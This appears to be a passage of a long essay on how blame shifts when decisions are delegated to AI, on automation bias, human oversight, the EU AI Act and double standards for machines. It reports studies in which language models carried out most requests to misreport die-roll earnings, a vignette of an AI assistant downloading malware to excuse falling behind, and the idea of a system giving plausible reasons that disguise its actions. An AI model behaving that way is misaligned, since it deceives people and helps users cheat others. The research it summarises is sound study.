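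Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions for a human and for a language model. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't reliably ask the model for more cheating than the human. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%, while about half of the human agents refused, even though the researchers paid them to comply.

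The results were similar when participants had to declare earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time, participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents. The models carried out about 60% of the requests for full cheating, still more than human agents did.

The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty did much less for most of the models. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, which would stop some of the cheating but wouldn't change what people are willing to ask for.

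Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group risks losing its money unless members contribute enough to a common fund. Selfish players in that game can lose their own money, whereas Köbis and colleagues' participants lost nothing by reporting a false six.

### Whether delegating reduces punishment

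Someone who delegates an unfair decision to another person can escape most of the punishment for it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four with 20 points to divide. One student, the decider, could split the points equally or take 9, give 9 to a partner and leave 1 each for the other two. The decider could also let the partner choose. One of the two students who could lose out could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

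When student deciders chose the unfair split themselves, they lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the partner chose it, they lost 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have anticipated this, since 17% delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair result:

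delegator's share of responsibility = (probability after delegating − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

In this game, 17% of deciders chose the unfair split directly, and 56% delegated to partners who chose it about 40% of the time. The probability of an unfair result before anyone acted was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.394. Delegating raised it to 0.40, and the partner's choice then raised it to 1. The delegator caused about 1% of the total increase, so the formula assigns them about 1% of the responsibility. Students gave the delegator about a quarter of the punishment, so the formula correctly predicts that the partner is punished more but underestimates the delegator's share.

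Under the formula, the delegator is fully responsible if the delegate is certain to act unfairly, as a program that always maximises profit would be. But in an experiment described in *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, people punished the delegator less, and the intermediary more, even though the intermediary could not have produced a fair result. A delegator may therefore avoid some punishment even when the delegate had no choice.

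Delegating to a random device also gave deciders some protection from punishment. When they delegated to a computerised die and it produced the unfair split, they lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when they chose that split themselves. Delegating to a die protected them less than delegating to a partner did, perhaps because nobody can punish a die.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was either another person or an equally accurate algorithm. The affected participant could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units (€4).

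| Who gave the wrong answer | Decider's average reward, human delegate available | Decider's average reward, machine delegate available |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| Delegate | 8.26 | 12.96 |

Participants rewarded decision-makers even after failures, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. Delegating raised the reward significantly only when the delegate was a machine. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

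The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The researchers tested each column separately but not whether the increase was larger for machines. A rough comparison of the two increases, 12.96 and 8.26, using the published averages and standard deviations, suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Participants also showed little sign of exploiting the difference, since the shares who delegated to the machine (56%) and to the human (46%) were not significantly different.

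Delegating to a human shifted far less blame here than in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, probably because nobody had chosen to be unfair. Getting a puzzle wrong is not very blameworthy, so there was little blame to shift.

By contrast, an earlier experiment, *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), found that people were reluctant to let a machine do a task that affected someone else's pay, and that observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither low trust in the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained this. These observers were impartial, whereas Feier and colleagues asked the people who would lose the money. Someone may also think it careless to leave another person's pay to a machine, yet be forgiving when the machine makes a mistake.

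People don't seem to feel less guilty when they share a decision with a machine than when they share it with a person. Kirchkamp and Strobel had participants decide jointly with either a person or a machine how to divide money, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt (*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, 2018).

### Advice and teamwork

Many people use AI for advice but make the decision themselves. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. A representative sample of 633 people in the US could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-makers.

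Selfish advice reduced the punishment of selfish decision-makers by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a human. Participants spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice, 4.33 if an AI had recommended the selfish choice, and 4.35 if a human had. They spent about 6.1 if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Participants held the decision-maker more responsible when the selfish advice came from an AI, but didn't punish more.

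Working with an AI seems to increase how responsible people hold a person for harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. Participants considered stories in which a two-member lending team at a bank did something harmful, such as discriminating against applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused the harm. They held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. This held even when they imagined being the human in the team.

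Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants thought the AI had less freedom to act, and that this helped explain the effect. Seeing less of a mind in the AI did not help explain it. All four studies concerned bank loans, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance.

If these results hold up, they create a bad incentive. Someone who hands a task over completely may get some leniency when the machine fails, while someone who stays involved, and might catch the mistake, takes more of the responsibility. But the evidence for leniency is weak, and no experiment has compared full delegation with oversight in the same scenario.

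### Officials who follow or override an algorithm

Legal scholars have worried that judges will follow algorithms to protect themselves. Harry Surden argues that if a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score. Following the algorithm is safer because the judge can cite the score as a justification.

There is some evidence that judges act this way. Alex Albright found that in borderline bail cases in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to decide leniently. Albright suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if things go wrong, though some may simply have found it persuasive.

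In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public assigns blame this way. In their first study, 2,765 people in the US read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Respondents gave about 9% more blame to a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation than to one who had decided alone, and about 6% more to a judge who had overridden an algorithm's advice to imprison the driver.

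Following the algorithm therefore didn't reduce how much respondents blamed the judge, though they blamed the algorithm as well. The effects were small (d between 0.16 and 0.28), and the algorithm made no significant difference compared with advice from a probation officer. It also didn't affect whether respondents would vote for the judge. In a second study with new respondents, the differences in blame disappeared.

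That study suggested why the average changes so little. Respondents who trusted experts tended to blame the judge more for overriding the algorithm, while those who distrusted experts tended to blame the judge less. Some respondents also blamed the judge more for following the algorithm because they thought the judge had given up the duty to decide.

On this evidence, a judge has little to gain from following an algorithm she disagrees with. But she may not know that, and a single advertisement by an election opponent about a risk score she ignored could worry her more than the average survey answer.

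### Doctors who disagree with AI

For radiologists, the risk of disagreeing looks more serious. Michael Bernstein's team at Brown University asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Their 2025 article in the journal NEJM AI gives the share who sided with the patient:

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
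| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the radiologist and the AI both missed a problem, jurors were not reliably more lenient than when the radiologist had used no AI, but they were much harsher when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

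Legal risk gives radiologists a reason to accept whatever the AI flags. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a flag as a false alarm spares the patient an unnecessary test, but if the radiologist is wrong, the AI's finding becomes evidence in court. Accepting every flag is safer for the radiologist but leads to unnecessary tests for patients.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors judged radiologists less severely when they knew how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense because if half of an AI's flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one isn't obviously careless.

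Mock jurors are also less likely to blame a radiologist who reviews a scan twice. In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, nearly 75% thought a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who had reviewed it twice, although the conclusion was equally wrong. Hospitals could protect their doctors by requiring two readings, but the second would take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. Bernstein warns in a Penn State article that views of AI and liability are changing quickly, so these percentages may change.

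Overriding an algorithm counted against the radiologist much more than against the judge, probably because the radiologist seemed better able to prevent the harm. If an AI finds a bleed on a scan, jurors know the bleed was there to find. A risk score only estimates what a defendant might do, so a judge who disagrees with it hasn't overlooked anything visible.

### Why people want a human in the loop

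A "human in the loop" is a person who reviews or approves a machine's decisions before they take effect. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found widespread support for human control in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Across nine studies, participants objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. They objected even when the decision turned out well, but found machines more acceptable when they only gave advice. Surveys cited in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) show that people accept AI in healthcare more readily when it assists professionals than when it replaces them.

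People have practical reasons for this preference. A reviewer might have noticed that a student in the Robodebt scheme had worked for only half the year. A person can also hear an appeal and explain a refusal. The experiments with adjustable forecasts also showed that people like having some control over a decision, even when they barely use it.

Not everyone insists on a human. The patients with macular disease, for example, hardly minded whether a person or an AI checked their results.

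### What automation bias does to checking

A reviewer helps only if she notices when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It leads people to miss problems the system doesn't report, and to follow its advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong.

Linda Skitka and colleagues used a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants with a usually reliable computer aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to report. Participants without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, because they were watching the instruments themselves.

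Wrong suggestions from an AI also mislead experienced people, though less often than novices. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and 46% when it was wrong.

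People also seem to check AI's work less as they grow more confident in it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which office workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

An accurate machine makes the reviewer's job harder in another way. Suppose a benefits program decides 99% of claims correctly and a reviewer checks 200 of its decisions a day, of which two are wrong on average. If she catches one of them but mistakenly changes 5% of the correct decisions, she removes one error and adds about ten. To do more good than harm, she has to leave more than about 99.5% of the correct decisions alone. A good reviewer would therefore approve almost every decision, so her approval rate would look much like that of a reviewer who never reads the files.

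Alternatively, the person can decide and the machine can check. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found in experiments that people made similar decisions whether a machine or another human was there to correct them. A machine doesn't get bored, but it can only catch the kinds of error it can recognise.

### When the reviewer mainly absorbs blame

A reviewer can do little to improve a machine's decision if she has too little time to check it, can't see how the machine reached it, or faces trouble for overruling it. Her approval still makes the decision look like hers, which puts her in an office version of the moral crumple zone. The experiments on powerless intermediaries and mixed teams suggest that people would blame her if the decision caused harm.

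People may also judge someone supervising a machine by different standards than someone acting without one. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* describes three experiments in which 1,811 people judged drivers in situations where someone was bound to get hurt. Participants judged ordinary drivers by whether they minimised the harm, but gave more weight to moral rules about how to act when judging people supervising a self-driving car. A supervisor who intervenes to save the most lives may therefore get less credit than an ordinary driver would.

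Human review can be nominal, as a case from US health insurance shows. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna said that the system sped up payments and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. Patients sued the company, not the doctors who had signed the rejections, so a reviewer doesn't always take the blame. In this case, however, reporters had obtained internal records of how the system worked, and patients and jurors seldom see such records.

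Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look legitimate. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they use the algorithm.

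### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
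- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some policing and border control uses are exempt from this rule.

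These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The duties address some of the conditions that turn a reviewer into a scapegoat, because a person with real authority and support can overrule the machine. They do less to counter automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent it, so making reviewers aware of it is unlikely to be enough. The act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. An organisation could measure that share by slipping known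 errors into a reviewer's caseload and counting how many she finds.

### Indifference after unfair treatment by AI

Oversight also depends on people outside the organisation caring enough about unfairness to object to it. *AI-Induced Indifference* (2025), by Raina Zhang, Ellie Kyung and colleagues, found that unfair treatment by an AI can make people less willing to object. In four experiments, 2,425 participants received an unfair share of something from either an AI or a human. They could later give something up to punish a different person who had behaved unfairly. Participants were less likely to do this if an AI had treated them unfairly than if a human had.

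Zhang, Kyung and colleagues found that participants blamed the AI less than the human for the same unfair decision, and that this reduced their desire to punish injustice afterwards. The effect appeared even when the later decision was in a different setting.

People in the comparison group had just suffered unfair treatment by a human, and their anger could explain some of the gap by making them more willing to punish. The experiments also measured only one decision, soon after the unfair treatment, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. If it does, an employer whose scheduling program treats staff unfairly could face fewer complaints about the program and fewer objections when a manager mistreats someone.

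## Whether a stricter standard for machines is justified

People often hold machines to a stricter standard than the humans they would replace, but that doesn't show the stricter standard is justified. Critics call it inconsistent. Defenders point out that machines can fail everywhere at once, can't be punished, make decisions that are hard to explain, and are new enough that people can still refuse them. Each of these points is true of some systems, but most of the points distinguish machines from individual people much better than from institutions.

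### The charge of inconsistency

Imagine a town whose welfare office wrongly refuses 300 of every 10,000 claims. A program would wrongly refuse 200, and the town rejects it because 200 is too many for a machine. The charge against the town runs as follows:

1. A wrongful refusal costs a claimant the same money whether a clerk or a program makes it.
2. Anyone who accepts a harm from one source and rejects it from another should be able to name a difference that matters. "It was a machine" only repeats who did it.
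3. By keeping the office, the town chooses 100 more wrongful refusals for every 10,000 claims. If the harm were a fatal crash, it would be choosing more deaths.

The office refuses some people whom the program would have paid. The town could correctly answer that the program would also refuse some people whom the office would have paid, but there are fewer of them. The larger group is easier to overlook because nobody can tell who is in it.

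The charge concerns choice and acceptable risk, so it doesn't require anyone to blame the clerk and the program equally.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. By that principle, a defence of a stricter standard for machines has to show that using a machine raises the stakes or makes the harm harder to prevent or repair.

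### One program and a hundred clerks

A program can make the same mistake in every case it handles. To see why this might matter, suppose a change in the benefit rules affects 5,000 claimants. In one country, 100 clerks handle 50 claims each. Each clerk has a 5% chance of misreading the new rule, independently of the others, and a clerk who misreads it will refuse all 50 claims wrongly. In another country, one program handles all 5,000 claims and has a 5% chance of containing the same misreading.

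The expected number of wrongful refusals is equal:

- Clerks: 100 × 0.05 × 50 = 250
- Program: 0.05 × 5,000 = 250

The range of outcomes is very different:

| | 100 clerks | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no wrongful refusals | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of more than 500 | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance of all 5,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

If each refusal does the same damage regardless of how many others there are, neither country is worse off on average. Some people might even prefer the program, since it harms nobody 19 times out of 20. But harm often grows faster than the number of errors. If an appeals office can correct only 500 refusals before people fall behind on their rent, the program leaves an average of 225 people waiting (0.05 × 4,500), while the clerks leave fewer than one.

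This is a good reason to be stricter with the program than with any single clerk, but a weaker reason to be stricter with it than with the welfare office, because the example assumed that clerks err independently. Clerks who learn the rule from the same faulty manual will all get it wrong. Zerilli and colleagues make a similar point about supreme courts, whose rulings bind everyone in the same legal position. The danger comes from one decision controlling many cases, whether through a program or a manager's memo.

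### Whether different systems fail together

Using several suppliers protects people only if the suppliers' systems make different mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because the failures coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested how often language models from different companies make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those built by different companies.

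Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms choosing whom to interview for the same job. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would all reject the same 75%.

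These figures overstate the harm, because 20 perfectly accurate firms would also agree with one another, and some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. And when Kim and colleagues let each firm hire only one person, the applicants who found work under a single shared model got jobs they liked better, since they had more offers to choose from. Still, an applicant whom one model misjudges can't count on a different brand of model to judge them correctly.

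### Judging all AI systems by one

If systems fail together, people have some reason to distrust one after seeing another fail. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested how far people generalise in this way, an effect called spillover. Participants read about a human or AI assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues suffered as a result. In a neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how inclined the assistant and others like it would be to act immorally.

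In the first experiment, 720 participants answered questions about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. The assistant in the second experiment was named Ezal, and 684 participants answered questions about AIs and humans in general.

| Group that participants rated | After the neutral act | After the immoral act | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
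| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group, and this effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans. In the second, the damage spread to all AIs but not reliably to all humans, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. But even after reading about the AI's misconduct, participants thought AIs were less inclined to immorality than humans, so the double standard is in how much their opinions changed.

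That movement may be reasonable because, as in the forecasting experiments, people have far more experience of humans than of the machine, so they can learn more from a single machine than from a single human. The second experiment also changed three things at once (the name, the breadth of the groups, and having everyone rate both groups), so it is hard to know which change removed the spillover for humans.

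*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 people, on mistakes in government services. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most unemployment benefit calculations wrong. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person in Arkansas was to make wrong calculations. The averages were 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. When participants also read that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the averages were 4.64 and 4.45, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Participants seem to have assumed that government algorithms are much alike until they were told otherwise.

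How much one failure should worry people about another system depends on what the two share. If *s* is the chance that the second system contains the same faulty part, and *b* is how common such faults are otherwise, then:

chance that the second system has the fault = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose a second system's chance of failing, *b*, is 10%. If it shares nothing with the first system, the first one's failure leaves that chance at 10%. If there is an even chance that they share the faulty part, it rises to 55%. Two robotaxis running the same software are very likely to share the faulty part, so a regulator who sees one car drive into a construction zone has good reason to restrict the whole fleet. A robotaxi and a benefits program are very unlikely to share it.

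Language models from rival companies are partly alike, probably more so than their brand names suggest. Longoni and colleagues thought government systems were unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies build them separately or buy them from different suppliers. That assumption is less safe when the suppliers all build on the same few language models.

People sometimes generalise too far from a machine's failures. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. People also read too much into an AI's failure at something humans find easy, according to the study abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't draft a contract either, but the same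 inference about an AI can be badly wrong.

Overgeneralising can hurt the people who do it. In three of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for public services that used algorithms, including benefits for families with children. Some people might go without money they are owed because a different program failed in another state.

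### Punishment and correction

A slide apparently from an old IBM presentation carries the warning that a computer "can never be held accountable". In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Masley replies that punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and that companies have stronger ways to change a machine. They can record everything a car does, take it off the road and rewrite its software. Nobody can do this to a human driver, and in Florida even a drunk driver who kills someone can eventually drive again.

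Masley wrote partly in response to the robotaxi that killed the cat in San Francisco, and makes a rough personal estimate that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. The comparison of what happens afterwards is more persuasive, because many of those drivers never stop, while the name on a robotaxi's door identifies its company.

Zerilli and colleagues go further, arguing that threats of dismissal or prison exist because people have motives that lead them astray, and that a machine without such motives doesn't need them. This argument overlooks the people who build and use the machine. A company may want to save money on testing, and a user may want an AI to cheat, as some participants did in the die-roll experiments.

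Masley's argument also depends on the company wanting to correct the fault. Waymo has strong reasons to, because its accidents make the news. The agency behind Robodebt kept averaging incomes for almost three years after the complaints began. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that rules that put a human in charge can make this worse, because they shift accountability from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

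Correcting a machine also requires understanding what went wrong. A reader commenting on Masley's post points out that if engineers could find the line of code behind a decision, they could be confident in the repair. Nobody can find such a line in a system that learned its behaviour from data. Waymo's freeway problems came back after the company tried to fix them. An update also reaches every car, so a bad repair spreads as quickly as a good one.

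A machine's inability to suffer punishment is therefore a poor reason for a stricter standard, except for people who value punishment for its own sake and worry about retribution gaps. A better reason is that the owner may be unable or unwilling to correct the machine. Regulators can test for that by asking whether the owner keeps records, can stop the system quickly, and has checked that earlier repairs worked. They could ask a welfare office the same questions about its staff.

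Masley wants to keep holding machines to higher standards. The fact that machines are easier to correct can be a reason to expect more of them.

### Explaining a decision

In 2018, a committee of the UK's House of Lords concluded that AI with a substantial effect on someone's life was unacceptable unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying its use. Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard, because people can't fully explain their decisions either. A bank employee may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, then honestly cite the applicant's income. Judges give written reasons, but research suggests that prejudicial news coverage influences them about as much as it influences jurors.

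Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to say what kind of explanation is enough. One can explain a chess computer's move by the physics of its circuits, by the design of its program, or by treating it as an agent with reasons, which moved its queen to avoid losing it. Dennett calls the last of these the intentional stance. People normally explain one another this way, and they don't ask judges to explain decisions in terms of brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think AI should have to give the same kind of explanation. For example, an insurer's program could show a driver that she would have got the cheapest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

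Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but argues that the important difference lies in what remains hidden. Hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly, work similarly in everyone, and have a long track record, while those in AI change quickly and vary between systems. A prejudiced lender tends to discriminate in ways that regulators know to look for, but a program might discriminate in new ways. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would decide to do.

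Kim and colleagues' results suggest that AI systems are less varied than Hill assumes, at least among language models. But similar systems can still fail in ways people don't expect, and the tendency to misread AI failures supports Hill on that point. The objection is a better argument for testing than for explanations, though, because, as Hill says, a dangerous system could offer plausible reasons that disguise what it is doing. A long record of good decisions under varied conditions would be more reassuring.

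Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard of explanation for machines. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle. One could take the intentional stance and say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. That makes sense of the dive, but to know what to change, an engineer needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor.

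Günther and Kasirzadeh add that the decisions of some systems have no reasons behind them that people would recognise. A program that identifies dogs in photographs may rely on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, so an approximate explanation in ordinary words might misrepresent how the program works. They also argue that people bear more responsibility for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's, because they control the algorithm's design.

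The Boeing example is convincing for software whose workings engineers can trace, but less so for a large neural network, where the number of layers and the strength of the connections seldom explain why one applicant was rejected. The argument from control also applies to institutions, because people write an agency's rules and investigators can examine them, as the Robodebt commission did. If being designed is a reason for closer scrutiny, a welfare office should be scrutinized as closely as a program, and more closely than an individual clerk.

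Much of this disagreement eases when one considers who needs the explanation. An investigator needs to know how the system works to prevent the next failure. A woman refused a benefit needs reasons she can check and challenge, whether a clerk or a machine made the decision. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, recommends keeping the existing human standard for refusal letters, partly because it leaves the agency fully responsible however the decision was made.

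Philosophers still disagree about what decision-makers owe the people they decide about. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers have a duty to give these people proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate it. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg respond to a different claim, that everyone has a general right to an explanation. They consider such a right often unnecessary or unworkable, according to MINT's summary in *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*.

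### Refusing a new risk

People can reject a new technology more easily than one that daily life already depends on, such as cars. This gives the public a reason to set strict conditions early, while it has the power to enforce them. The difficulty, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, and by the time they know, too much depends on it to control it easily.

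Caution can be worthwhile even when a program looks better on average. Suppose a new program is equally likely to cause 50 fewer wrongful refusals a month than the staff, or 30 more. If the agency adopts it permanently, it can expect 10 fewer a month. If it tries the program in one small office first, and adopts it everywhere only if it makes fewer wrongful refusals than the staff, it can expect 25 fewer a month after the trial, because it can drop the program if it does worse. This argument supports trials, but not a permanent ban.

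Consent is a weaker defence of a stricter standard than it seems, because the people at risk often can't give it. Longoni and colleagues point out that claimants can't choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their case. They can only decide whether to apply. A pedestrian consents to neither the risk from a robotaxi nor the risk from a drunk driver. A passenger who books a driverless ride does consent, but only for herself.

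Society puts up with some road deaths today because it can't abolish driving tomorrow, but that doesn't excuse the deaths or justify refusing something that would reduce them. When a new option would replace the old one, rejecting it means choosing to keep the old risk. If driverless cars were already the norm and a company proposed replacing them with human drivers who caused five times as many injuries, few people would agree. Preferring human drivers today therefore looks like status quo bias.

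A stricter standard based on novelty also becomes harder to justify over time. Hill concedes that there might be no relevant difference between AI and people if AI changed slowly and had a long, predictable record. Waymo has built up much of that record on city streets, but much less on freeways.

### Which systems need a stricter standard

The four defences apply to different systems to different degrees:

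| System | What justifies extra strictness | What doesn't | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula in one office | Very little | Failures are small, and staff can check the sums | The same accuracy and reasons as from a clerk |
| National benefits program | One mistake reaches everyone, and claimants can't opt out | The lack of anyone to punish, since officials are answerable | Trials, a way to stop it, and enough staff for appeals |
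| Robotaxi fleet | Cars share software, and repairs can fail | Novelty, on streets where the record is long | Fleet-wide limits when a fault recurs |
| Language models that screen job applicants | Rival products can reject the same people, for reasons that are hard to recover | The mere fact that a person isn't deciding | Checks on who gets rejected everywhere |

A national benefits rule that human staff apply would need much the same safeguards as the program in the second row. A government that requires them only for the program is inconsistent, even if each requirement is sensible.

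These requirements mostly concern how a system fails and who can repair it. They don't show that a machine should make fewer errors on average than people do. Zerilli and colleagues generally oppose double standards, but they think that if AI could become far more accurate and less biased than people, regulators would probably be justified in requiring it to be.

Whether insisting on a stricter standard helps depends on how quickly developers respond. Suppose the town handles 10,000 claims a year, and a better program that wrongly refuses only 100 a year will arrive in 18 months. If the town uses the current program until then, 300 claims will be wrongly refused. If rejecting the current program brings the better one in six months, the total over the same 18 months falls to 250, and the stricter standard has helped. If rejecting it brings the better one only three months early, the total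 rises to 400.

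## What standards the public asks of AI

How strict a standard should be is partly a political question, so the public's preferences matter. In surveys, large majorities want AI to be extremely safe, to develop more slowly and to stay under human control. Most of the questions leave out what people would have to give up to get this, and few of the answers are specific enough to test a system against.

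### As safe as flying

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. According to the article, experts estimate that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times that of commercial aviation.

The article gives the inputs for this figure but not the calculation. The risk of dying on a flight is about 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. A risk 4,000 times higher would mean 600,000 deaths a year, which fits Noetel's comparison to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day (5 × 330 people × 365 days). For AI, the article cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

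The missing step is how many people a catastrophe would kill. The percentages match those from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which a catastrophe meant AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. Forecasters with strong track records put the chance of that at 2.13%, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected deaths are:

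- Extinction: 0.0038 × 8 billion = 30 million
- Other catastrophes: (0.0213 − 0.0038) × 800 million = 14 million

That makes 44 million deaths over 75 years, or about 590,000 a year, which is 3,900 times the toll of flying. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% and 3%, which works out to about 28,000 times the toll of flying, close to the 30,000 that Noetel gives for AI experts. If Noetel's team calculated it this way, their arithmetic is correct.

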